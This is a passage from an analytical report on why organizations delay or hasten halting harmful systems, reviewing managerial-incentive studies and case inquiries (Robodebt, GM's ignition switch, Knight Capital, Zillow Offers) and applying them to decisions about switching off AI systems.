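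New bank chief executives raised the ratio of bad-loan provisions to income by 8.5% in their first quarter. Lending fell by about 7% in the year the chief executive changed. Sarkar and colleagues consider three possible motives, which should each affect the bank's share price differently.

| Why a new chief executive might recognize more losses | Expected effect on the share price |
|---|---|
| **To make later profits look better by comparison** | None |
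| **To reveal the true state of the bank** | Rise |
| **To avoid blame for loans the predecessor made** | Fall |

Over the three days around the new chief executive's first results, the bank's share price fell by 1.7% relative to what overall market movements would predict. The extra provisions mostly reflected loans that later went bad, so they were more than an accounting trick. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that new chief executives knew too little about the loans they had inherited and protected themselves by lending less. The fall in lending did not come from cutting off failing borrowers whom the previous chief executive had supported with new loans. The researchers found no similar changes at state-owned companies outside banking, where a newcomer can more easily find out what the company owns.

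The share price is the weakest evidence for this interpretation. Investors who learn that a bank's loans are worse than they thought may sell its shares even if the new chief executive is only being honest, although earlier research found that investors usually welcome such honesty. If the interpretation is right, though, a newcomer who can't tell which of an organization's AI systems are dangerous might withdraw several safe ones.

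### Weak oversight

A manager who does not fear dismissal can keep a failing business going for longer. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, many American states passed laws that made such takeovers harder. The strictest, known as business combination laws, barred a hostile buyer from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years unless the board had agreed beforehand.

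Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they are better protected from takeovers. They used 224,188 yearly observations of American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995. A state's law covers companies incorporated there, wherever their plants are. For example, two plants in New York might share the same local economy but have owners incorporated in different states. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the plant whose owner was incorporated in Delaware would have gained protection. Comparing such plants separates the effect of the law from that of a local recession.

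| | Usual rate per year | Change after the law |
|---|---|---|
| **Company closes or sells a plant** | about 9% | −2.5 percentage points |
| **Company builds or buys a plant** | about 6.5% | −1.9 percentage points |

Bertrand and Mullainathan also estimated the effects on plant closures and plant sales separately. For every 100 plants, protected companies closed about one fewer each year and sold about two fewer.

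Once managers were safe from takeover, they built fewer plants, and the overall size of their companies did not change significantly. Managers who wanted to run larger companies would have built more. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that the average manager prefers a "quiet life". Closing a plant can mean confronting a union, dismissing staff and arguing with the plant's own managers. Opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting the balance of power inside the company. A manager with these preferences would be slow both to launch an AI system and to withdraw it.

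Affected plants became less efficient overall. They dropped by more than one percentile in their industry's productivity ranking, and their return on capital fell by about 0.8 percentage points. The fall in productivity grew over time, so it was not just a brief disruption. The fall in return on capital is less certain, because it nearly vanishes once the comparison allows for large and small plants having good years at different times. The study can't identify which plants the owners should have closed, and keeping a plant open isn't necessarily a mistake.

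In the year before a law passed, companies in that state were already 1.7 percentage points more likely than usual to open or acquire a plant, a difference too large to put down to chance, so something other than the law may have been changing at these companies. Plant closures and sales showed no such shift beforehand. They fell by 1.1 points in the year of the law, 2.4 points a year later and 3.5 points after that, as one would expect if the law was the cause.

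The most serious objection to research based on anti-takeover laws is that the laws themselves may have changed little. *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014) argues that this research has serious flaws, and that economists would have to reassess most of what they believe about the threat of takeover. By the late 1980s, a board could already defend itself with a "poison pill", which dilutes a hostile buyer's stake by letting the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply. Once courts had upheld this defence, a further law may have added very little protection. Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, applied current statistical methods to the usual research design and found little evidence that the laws had any consistent effect on companies.

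Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, take a position in between, arguing that a law's effect depends on a company's existing defences, the other laws in its state and the court decisions in force at the time. They also point out that many companies can't be treated as if the laws had reached them by chance. Greyhound's executives, for example, all but wrote Arizona's law. Bertrand and Mullainathan found such lobbying reassuring, since a law obtained by one company is unlikely to reflect a broad change in a state's economy. But the lobbying also means researchers should at least leave out the companies that asked for the protection.

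If managers do seek a quiet life, competition may prevent it. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* reports a significant drop in operating performance, and increases in wages, overheads and the price paid for supplies, only in industries with little competition. The paper relies on the same laws, so it is open to the same doubts. On this evidence, a government agency with no competitors would be more likely than a leading AI developer to keep a bad system running out of inertia. But competition can also make a halt more expensive, which gives the developer's managers another reason to keep the system running.

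### A manager's only product

The head of a small drug firm may have nothing else to work on if the firm's drug fails. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, examined 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002, and compared mature firms with early-stage firms, which had not yet successfully developed a drug. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials look for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it on more patients.

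Early-stage firms were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their drugs had much less promising Phase II results and were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. If these firms had advanced more drugs because their drugs were better, the results should have been better too. The pattern was stronger among early-stage firms with large cash reserves, which could pay for another trial without first persuading new investors. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers are reluctant to abandon their only viable drug, even when abandoning it would be better for shareholders. Managers with several drugs in development can drop a weak one and keep their jobs.

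The main weakness is that the two kinds of firm may have had different drugs to choose from. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that firms choose which compounds to test for commercial as well as scientific reasons. Suppose that the remaining trials would cost 20 and that a drug has a 10% chance of approval. Continuing makes sense if an approved drug would earn 300, since the expected earnings are 30, but not if it would earn 100. A firm may therefore have good reason to continue with an unpromising drug if the market for it is large. Differences in cash reserves don't rule out this explanation, because investors may have given more money to the firms with the most valuable markets.

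Managers of an AI start-up with one product, like those of an early-stage drug firm, would lose far more from a permanent shutdown than managers at a large company that sells many other things. A temporary halt should be easier for them to accept, unless the firm would run out of money before the system was running again.

### Short horizons

The best-known evidence that managers put short-term results first comes from a survey of 401 financial executives and in-depth interviews with another 20, reported in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2004). Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value in exchange for smooth earnings, and 55% said they would avoid starting a very valuable project if it meant missing the current quarter's earnings forecast.

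In the 2005 version of their paper, Graham and colleagues added that managers would rather make business decisions that could cause long-term harm than use permissible accounting choices to reach a target. This preference might be unusually strong in their sample because, according to Duke University's announcement *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, the survey took place in late 2003. That was soon after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom had made any adjustment to the accounts look suspicious.

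Executives have little reason to invent such an admission and may, if anything, understate it. But the survey did not measure how much value they would sacrifice. An executive who would delay a small project by a month counts towards the 78%, as does one who would cancel the company's best project. In a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) called legal destruction of shareholder value pervasive and perhaps even routine. The survey percentages support the claim that it is common.

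Researchers can estimate the size of these agency problems from records of what executives do. Companies often pay chief executives partly in shares and options that they may not sell until a set date, when the award "vests". Executives tend to sell then, so they care especially about the share price that quarter. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2012) measured how much of a chief executive's equity was due to vest in each quarter. The vesting dates depend mostly on awards made several years earlier, so current business conditions are unlikely to have caused them.

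An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity was associated with an annualized fall in the growth of research spending and net capital investment equal to 0.2% of total assets. That fall is 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets, or about $20 million for a company with assets of $10 billion. Edmans and colleagues also found that companies issued more optimistic earnings guidance, and analysts raised their forecasts, in quarters when more equity vested. Both findings are consistent with chief executives wanting a high share price when they sell their shares.

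The main weakness of this evidence is that investing less isn't always a mistake. A chief executive with shares to sell may look harder for waste and cancel projects that weren't worth funding. Edmans (2019), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, acknowledges that even when incentives clearly cause an action, it is difficult to show that the action erodes long-term value. The results on takeovers also count against the strongest claims about short-termism. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that productivity fell when antitakeover laws reduced the pressure on managers. It should have risen if the main effect of that pressure had been to make managers open and close plants just to look productive, as some economists had suggested.

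The executives in the vesting study cut spending. A chief executive who wants higher earnings this quarter might likewise cancel an expensive training run, which brings in no revenue yet. The same chief executive would be reluctant to withdraw a released model that customers pay for, even if it is much more dangerous than the one in training.

### Managers who take too little risk

Shareholders can limit the damage from any one company's failure by spreading their money over many companies, but a manager has only one job at a time. Amihud and Lev (1981), in *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers*, used this difference to explain why companies buy businesses unrelated to their own. Such a merger makes the company's earnings steadier, but shareholders gain nothing from that, because they could have bought shares in both companies themselves. Managers gain because the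 merger reduces what Amihud and Lev call "employment risk", the danger of losing a job or a professional reputation.

They tested this explanation in two ways and found the data consistent with it. But mergers can have many motives, and companies whose managers face little supervision may differ from others in ways that also affect what they buy. Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin (1998), in *Agency problems as antecedents to unrelated mergers and diversification*, questioned the original study's assumptions and methods.

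Gormley and Matsa (2016), in *Playing it safe?*, used the state takeover laws as a natural experiment. Once a law protected them from takeovers, managers took steps that made their company's share price less volatile and reduced the risk of financial distress, but also destroyed value. For example, they bought businesses likely to make the company safer, and its share price fell when they announced the purchase. The managers who stood to gain most from lower risk made most of these acquisitions.

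The doubts about the laws apply here as well, and the two studies that use them conflict. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that protected companies acquired fewer plants and saw no sign that they diversified more. Their plant records cover only manufacturing, so they could have missed purchases in other industries, but a manager who wants a quiet life would not normally look for companies to buy. Some managers may avoid effort and others may avoid risk, but neither study shows how many there are of each.

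This kind of caution is hard to correct by giving managers more shares. Suppose that continuing to run an AI system has a 60% chance of benefiting the company and a 40% chance of doing equal damage, so diversified shareholders want it to continue. The manager's wealth will rise or fall by a quarter, depending on the result. Economists often assume that people consider halving their wealth as bad as doubling it would be good. For a manager with that preference, running the system is worth as much as a certain gain of 1.9%. Now suppose that the company doubles the manager's stake, so that the manager's wealth will rise or fall by half. Running the system is then equivalent to a certain loss of 3.3%, so the manager switches it off.

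The rule set out at the start counts only averages, so doubling the manager's shares of both the harm and the gain should make no difference. However, a manager who dislikes risk gives extra weight to large losses. Gormley and Matsa warn that larger ownership stakes can make such managers more cautious for this reason.

Stock options pay more as the share price rises above a set level, but they cannot lose more value once they are worthless. Kellogg Insight's *How Risk Aversion Motivates Executives* describes research in which options reduced the caution of companies that had recently learned that their workers were exposed to a carcinogen. An operator that discovers a hidden danger in its AI system is in a similar position. If options make its managers less afraid of losses, the managers may also have one less reason to switch the system off when the danger is real.

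The closest evidence that cautious managers end activities early comes from a change in accounting rules. In the mid-2000s, a new American standard made companies count stock options as an expense, which made options less attractive as pay. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang, in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, found that managers of affected companies moved into safer lines of business and reduced their investment in riskier ones. Their total investment did not change significantly, so they were replacing risky activities and not simply saving money.

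Here, managers withdrew from existing businesses because their personal incentives had changed, although the businesses had not. However, the companies most affected had relied heavily on options, and some of them may have been ready to take less risk anyway. It is also harder to show that shareholders lost from the change than that the change happened.

### When caution leads to a shutdown

A cautious manager avoids whichever choice puts their own position at greater risk. Suppose a manager thinks that leaving an AI system running has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that would end their career. If switching it off has only a 3% chance of causing a disruption equally damaging to their career, the manager switches it off. If thousands of people rely on the system every day and switching it off has a 20% chance of causing such a disruption, the manager leaves it on. The system could be doing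 the same harm to the organization in both cases.

Managers' caution should therefore lead to early shutdowns when people would blame the manager for a failure, and when a halt is quiet, reversible and affects few customers. An experimental system at a large company often fits this description. Caution should lead managers to keep a system running when the halt itself would attract attention, or when the system brings in so much of the company's revenue that stopping it could cause financial distress. It may also do so when every competitor runs a similar system, because a manager who fails along with everyone else is harder to blame.

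The same manager may also react differently to a system in development and to one already in use. The predictions below are inferences from the studies of loans, factories, drugs and investment.

| What the manager wants | Unfinished system that only costs money | Released system that earns money but may cause harm later |
|---|---|---|
| **To avoid effort and conflict** | Neither cancel it nor hurry to release it | Leave it running |
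| **To protect their only product** | Continue | Leave it running |
| **To raise this year's earnings** | Cancel it | Leave it running |
| **To avoid blame** | Cancel it if its failure would be traced to them | Stop it only if stopping seems safer for their career |

Three of the four motives favour leaving a profitable system on, so managers seem more likely to be too cautious about systems in development than about systems that already earn money. The size of this imbalance depends on how easy the system is to stop. An engineer may be able to switch off an AI system in minutes, while closing a factory takes months of argument. A manager who wants a quiet life has less reason to resist an easy shutdown, but may also never get round to restarting the system, even after engineers have shown that it is safe.

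## Case reports: Robodebt, the GM ignition switch, Knight Capital and Zillow

Company records show how managers behave on average, but rarely what a particular manager knew when they let something harmful continue. Inquiries into failures sometimes establish this, because investigators read e-mails and question witnesses. Four well-documented cases are the Robodebt welfare-debt scheme, the GM ignition switch, Knight Capital's share-trading program and Zillow's house-buying business.

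### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme the Australian government began in 2015 to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. It used rule-based automation, not machine learning. According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme issued debt notices based on income averaging, a method that compared the incomes people had reported with tax office data.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Their income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system would apply that average to the fortnights when they earned nothing, and so calculate that the government had overpaid them. But a person's entitlement depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

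In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services obtained internal legal advice that income averaging was unlawful. In 2015, the department suggested that the plan would need new legislation, but then ignored its own suggestion. By the end of 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It held 46 days of hearings and heard from 115 witnesses (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). The commission put its recommendations for legal action against individuals in a sealed chapter, so the public record of who was responsible is incomplete.

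The commission found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister until September 2015, "allowed Cabinet to be misled". Officials had told him a few weeks earlier that the plan might need legislation, and he did not ask why that warning had disappeared. The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023) reports that he "rejected completely" the finding that he had misled Cabinet.

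Kathryn Campbell headed the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. The commission concluded that she knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent, because she knew that Morrison wanted to pursue it and that the government could not achieve its desired savings without income averaging (InQueensland, 2023). It also found that Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, learned of the 2014 legal advice from an e-mail in March 2017. The scheme continued for more than two years after that.

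The finding links Campbell's silence to what a superior wanted more directly than inquiries usually do, but it doesn't establish what she thought she would lose by speaking. A department head who raises a legal obstacle to a minister's savings plan may lose that minister's confidence, which would be a private cost of stopping (k in the shutdown rule). This explanation is an inference, but it fits the record better than simple ignorance does.

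Changing the minister did not end the unlawful scheme, though new chief executives often recognize losses on loans their predecessors made and a new minister might be expected to act similarly. According to the commission, Christian Porter, a later social services minister, should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it held. It found that another minister, Stuart Robert, had defended the scheme with statistics "which he knew could not be right". The passages about both men appear in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, where Bill Shorten, their political opponent, read them from the commission's report.

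These successors belonged to the same government as Morrison, so a minister who halted Robodebt would have embarrassed colleagues still in office. The scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, whose rival party had since taken office, accuses ministers of dismissing or ignoring repeated concerns for almost five years.

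The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. In 2020 it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement that included refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The commission's report, quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), calls the scheme a costly failure "in both human and economic terms".

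However, the scheme harmed welfare recipients long before it harmed the government. Suppose a government cared only about its budget. If the courts upheld the scheme, the government would keep A$750 million. If not, it would have to return the money and pay A$475 million more. Ignoring the cost of running the scheme, it would gain on average by continuing unless the chance of defeat exceeded about 61%. The 2014 advice suggested that the chance was high, but an official who expected to have moved on before any judgment had little reason to think much about that risk.

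Robodebt is therefore only partly a case of an operator harming itself. The officials' interests differed widely from the public's from the beginning, but if the principal is the government of the day rather than the public, the scheme seemed to serve it well for years.

### The GM ignition switch

General Motors' faulty ignition switch was a mechanical part, not an AI system, but investigators documented in unusual detail how responsibility for it passed from one group to another. The switch, fitted to the Chevrolet Cobalt and other cars, could slip out of position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and prevented the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM could not switch the cars off, but it could recall them, which is roughly what withdrawing a released AI system would involve.

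GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, gave this sequence of events:

| | What people at GM knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **2004–2005** | Cars could stall while moving, but the engineers investigating did not realize that the airbags would then fail | Committees debated whether any repair was worth the money |
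| **2006** | The engineer who had approved the weak switch knew that it needed more resistance to turning | He approved a stronger switch without changing the part number |
| **2007** | Airbags were failing to inflate in Cobalt crashes | Staff did not connect this with the switch, although people outside GM did |
| **2011** | There was a pattern of failures, and the switch might be to blame | The investigation languished, despite a warning from GM's outside lawyers about punitive damages |
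| **2013** | An expert working for a crash victim's lawyer had shown that the switch had changed | GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt |

The committees came up with several partial measures. According to Valukas (2014), *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, GM told its dealers in a February 2005 notice that drivers could turn off the ignition by accident, and suggested that customers take unessential items off their key chains. A presentation to one committee the following month listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

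Valukas found that nobody could say who had the authority to decide. "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility," he wrote, as quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Witnesses described the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others, and the "GM nod", in which people agreed to a plan in a meeting and then did nothing. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* adds that he found heavy pressure to keep costs down and a reluctance to report problems to superiors.

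These phrases became famous, but the sequence of events is stronger evidence. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* points out that several people knew of the salute and the nod, but nobody showed that either was widespread. It gives more weight to the finding that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Without notes, people could more easily avoid responsibility, and investigators later had less evidence of who had done so.

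Diffusion of responsibility explains the later years better than the earlier ones. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone knows that someone should act, but the GM engineers of 2004 and 2005 thought the switch defect was an inconvenience, not a danger. According to Valukas, as cited in MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), this classification made cost a consideration when it should have been irrelevant. A committee that rejected an expensive repair for an inconvenience was doing its job, given what its members believed. By 2011, however, staff knew that airbags were failing and suspected the switch, so their lack of urgency is harder to attribute to ignorance.

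The engineer who had approved the switch also had a private reason to keep quiet. He knew that it fell far below GM's own specification. He later falsely told the company's safety engineers that he had never changed it, which delayed them further. Admitting the change would have exposed his original mistake, as in the models where stopping a project reveals that the manager chose badly. Valukas's testimony doesn't establish that this was his motive.

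GM paid for the inquiry, and some critics thought it was too kind to senior management. *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), from the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, accused Valukas of leaving out evidence that GM's highest managers had regarded stalling in its cars as a safety defect. If that is right, more of the delay was deliberate rather than the result of confusion.

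GM dismissed 15 people after the inquiry. Geier (2014) reported an estimate that the recall and possible legal action would cost GM $2.5 billion, which Barclays analysts called too conservative. In 2015, GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case, and its compensation fund paid almost $600 million in claims, including claims for 124 deaths. An employee who had pushed for a recall in 2005 would have had to argue against the pressure to save money, with little prospect of credit for preventing crashes.

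### Knight Capital

The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its trading software. Unlike Robodebt and the ignition switch, this system mainly harmed the firm that ran it, which could have disconnected it at any moment.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains what went wrong. Knight's program received customers' orders to buy or sell shares and split them into smaller orders, which it sent to exchanges. One of the program's functions used to count the shares traded so that it could stop when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old function still worked.

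In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. A signal that had once switched on the old function now activated the new code. On the eighth server, incoming orders therefore started the old function, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked.

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., when Knight's system sent staff the first of 97 automatic e-mails that named the program and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an automatic alarm, and it became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell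 where the new ones came from.

Knight's technology team then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function there too. By the time the orders stopped, about 45 minutes after the opening, the program had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Personal incentives don't easily explain this delay. The final loss came to about $10 million per minute of faulty trading, and there is no sign that anyone at Knight gained from letting it continue. The program handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares, so disconnecting it would have interrupted real customers' orders. An employee who disconnected it over a false alarm might have faced awkward questions, but the SEC describes nobody who hesitated for this reason.

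Confusion and missing procedures explain more of Knight's delay than incentives do. Knight had no procedure for a serious incident, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. In terms of the shutdown rule, the employees' problem was that they did not know how large H was or which switch would remove it, rather than that they had the wrong shares of the harm and gain. Repairing the system while it ran would have been sensible only if a few minutes of trading did little damage. At $10 million a minute, the firm would have lost $50 million even if a repair had worked in five minutes.

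Incentives may explain more about the months before Knight's trading failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. In one group, Knight automatically shut down some trading strategies when losses passed a limit, so its staff knew such a control was possible. The people who could have extended it to the whole firm would have had to do the work themselves, while the firm would have received most of the benefit. The SEC did not determine whether that was why they did not extend it.

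The SEC was investigating breaches of a rule about controls, not motives, so the fact that its order doesn't mention careers or bonuses is only weak evidence that they did not matter. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. It also paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), which was small compared with what it had already lost. In July 2013, Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm.

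### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, closed a harmful automated business, Zillow Offers, even though no court or regulator required it to. Zillow Offers bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. The business depended on a forecast of what each home would sell for three to six months later. If the forecast was too high, Zillow paid too much.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, explained the closure on a call with investors on 2 November 2021 (Zillow Group, 2021). The company had aimed to come within 2% of breaking even on each home, before interest. In the second quarter it made 5.76%, and in the fourth it expected to lose between 5% and 7%. Barton acknowledged that Zillow could have blamed extraordinary events, adjusted its models and continued, but he thought it would be naive to assume that such events would not happen again.

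Zillow's decision to stop buying homes is what the argument from self-interest predicts. Barton was a co-founder of Zillow and its largest individual shareholder, so he would share in its gains and losses. He also had another business to run. Zillow's websites and related services earned $130 million before tax in the third quarter, while its homes business lost $422 million. The head of a drug firm with a single drug has no other business to run. Zillow stopped even though Opendoor, its main competitor, continued to buy homes.

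Closing Zillow Offers involved cutting about a quarter of Zillow's workforce, so many of the unit's staff would have lost their jobs by recommending it. The person who decided to close it would keep his job, and his wealth depended on the whole company.

Zillow made the final decision quickly, turning a pause in home buying into a permanent stop after about two weeks. In mid-October it had announced that it would sign no more contracts to buy homes that year. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) notes that the company attributed this pause to a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints".

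But Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It reduced the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). This comes to about $31,000 for each home it bought. At that rate, one more month of buying would have added roughly $100 million to the loss.

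Zillow's losses did not end as soon as it stopped signing new contracts. It still had to buy homes it had already agreed to buy, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on those homes. It also expected closing the business to cost $175 million to $230 million. An operator whose AI system has made commitments to customers might likewise have to meet them after stopping the system.

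It is less clear when Zillow's managers should have acted. The homes business lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020 and about $118 million in the first half of 2021. These losses did not prove that the business would fail, because Zillow expected consistent profits only once it was much larger. The unusually good second quarter was perhaps a better warning, because its 5.76% profit was also well outside the target range, so the forecasts were already unreliable. But managers have less reason to investigate an error that makes money.

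In October, Zillow blamed a shortage of labour, before it became clear that the company had overpaid for homes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Both problems were real, since Barton mentioned both in November. Managers may have preferred to announce the labour shortage first because it was less embarrassing, or they may have understood the forecasting problem only when they valued their homes at the end of the quarter. Zillow's public statements give only management's account, so they can't show which happened.

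### Where the harm fell

The four operators took very different lengths of time to stop:

| | Who was harmed first | Earliest recorded warning | Halt | Best-supported explanation of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | Welfare recipients | Legal advice in 2014 | 2020 | Officials' incentives |
| **GM switch** | Drivers and passengers | Reports of stalling by 2004 | 2014 | A mistaken classification, then diffuse responsibility |
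| **Knight Capital** | The firm | E-mails at 8:01 a.m. | About 10:15 a.m. the same day | Confusion and missing procedures |
| **Zillow Offers** | The firm | Large forecasting errors by mid-2021 | October and November 2021 | Uncertainty about whether the business could work |

The operators stopped much sooner when the harm fell on them first. This is consistent with the argument from self-interest, although other differences could also explain it. A firm can disconnect a trading program in seconds, while a recall involves thousands of dealers and customers. Trading losses are also easier to measure than a pattern of crashes. Self-interest did not ensure a halt in time, however. Knight's staff had strong reasons to stop the trading but took 45 minutes, long enough to ruin the firm's finances.

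### Why organizations abandon AI systems

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, looked at a wider range of systems and asked why organizations abandon them. They define abandonment as a decision to stop building or using an AI system, at any stage. They reviewed about 160 academic papers, press articles and reports, and sorted the possible reasons into six categories. They then applied these categories to two sets of real cases.

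The first set came from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 mentioned a response such as suspension or withdrawal. Chappidi and Singh excluded cases that did not involve AI and cases in which the organization had only changed the system or had brought it back, which left 91 abandoned systems. Organizations had released 85% of these systems before abandoning them.

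The second set came from an anonymous online survey of people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. Its 28 eligible respondents described 12 systems that their organizations had abandoned and 5 that the respondents thought should have been abandoned but were still in development. The table shows how many of the abandoned systems each category of reasons applied to. A system could have been abandoned for several reasons.

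| Reason for abandonment | Incident database (91 systems) | Survey (12 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethical concerns** | 81 | 3 |
| **Feedback or resistance from people affected** | 45–48 | 6 |
| **Legal or regulatory concerns** | 37–38 | 1 |
| **Technical difficulties in development** | 23–26 | 11 |
| **Organizational dynamics** | 3–10 | 8 |
| **Lack of money, time or expertise** | 4 | 6 |

The figures are ranges because the paper's text and summary table give different counts. The difference matters most for organizational dynamics, where the higher figure is more than three times the lower. But even by the higher count, organizational dynamics contributed to only 11% of the cases in the database, compared with two thirds of those in the survey. Chappidi and Singh point out that outsiders who report on an incident may not be able to see what happened inside the organization.

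Organizational dynamics here covers changed priorities, badly defined projects, customers who did not want the product and worries about confidential information, which is different from an agency problem. It also covers a lack of support from leaders, which came up in several of the survey cases. These reasons for ending a project suggest that a system without a powerful supporter is easy to stop, but they don't show that the organization was right to stop it, and a well-supported system might survive with worse faults.

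The five systems still in development are more relevant to agency problems. One respondent had warned that an AI system for extracting details from leases might invent information, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Another of the five was for detecting disease outbreaks. Respondents judged for themselves that these systems should have been stopped, and nobody checked whether their colleagues had good reasons to continue.

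Most respondents described no particular process for deciding whether to abandon a system. Some projects continued long after a basic problem had appeared. In one, the team abandoned its work only at the evaluation stage, when it realized that the method a colleague "was set on" was not scientifically rigorous. This resembles escalation of commitment, although the team may not have recognized the problem earlier.

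An organization's stated reason for withdrawing a system may not be its main one. When Stanford withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics said could spread misinformation, a spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Some halts are temporary. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed operations in Pittsburgh. Many of the survey respondents expected their organizations to return to an abandoned project if they had more staff or time. Managers who fear that a halt will look like an admission of failure may find it easier to stop if they can call it a postponement.

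### Hindsight and missing cases

Earlier warnings look clearer after a system has failed than they did at the time. Suppose that 1,000 systems are in use and 20 of them are dangerous. Staff raise a serious warning about 90% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the safe ones. That makes 18 warnings about dangerous systems and 98 about safe ones, so only about 16% of the warnings are right. If managers ignore every warning, investigators looking into the 20 disasters will find an ignored warning in 18 of them, and the managers will look reckless because the investigators won't see the 98 false alarms.

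This objection applies more strongly to some warnings than to others. Knight's staff received automatic e-mails that they had learned not to read, and GM's engineers in 2005 knew of stalling but not of the airbag failures. It would be unfair to judge either group as if they had known what investigators found later. But an official who receives legal advice that a particular method is unlawful does not need to estimate a probability from many similar cases, and can at least ask for a second opinion before the scheme continues.

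Inquiries also tend to follow disasters. If 100 operators discover that a system is harming them and 90 switch it off in time, investigators will probably study only the other 10. This makes failure to stop seem more common than it is. But investigators may also never examine a system that quietly harms its operator for years, or a useful one that was switched off too early. The cases can therefore show that officials' incentives, diffuse responsibility and missing procedures delay shutdowns, but not how often.

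The incident database has a similar bias, because it collects controversies. A better sample would include every system that staff had raised serious doubts about, whatever happened next. Chappidi and Singh's survey came closer by covering continued projects as well as abandoned ones, but it relied on volunteers, who were more inclined to describe projects their organizations had continued.

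## How AI developers halted or delayed halting their own systems in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI models repeatedly had to decide whether to stop one of their own systems. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, because it has published detailed accounts of several of these decisions. A developer can usually stop a test or a training run without asking a customer or a court, so long delays are harder to blame on practical difficulty than they were at General Motors.

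| Incident | Behaviour began | Someone inside noticed | Developer acted | What stopped | What kept running | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: GPT-4o update** | 24–25 April 2025, on release | Before release, when some testers had doubts | 27–28 April 2025 | The update | ChatGPT, on the earlier version | Unknown |
| **OpenAI: long-horizon model** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but weeks before 20 July 2026 | Staff access to the model | Unknown | Unknown |
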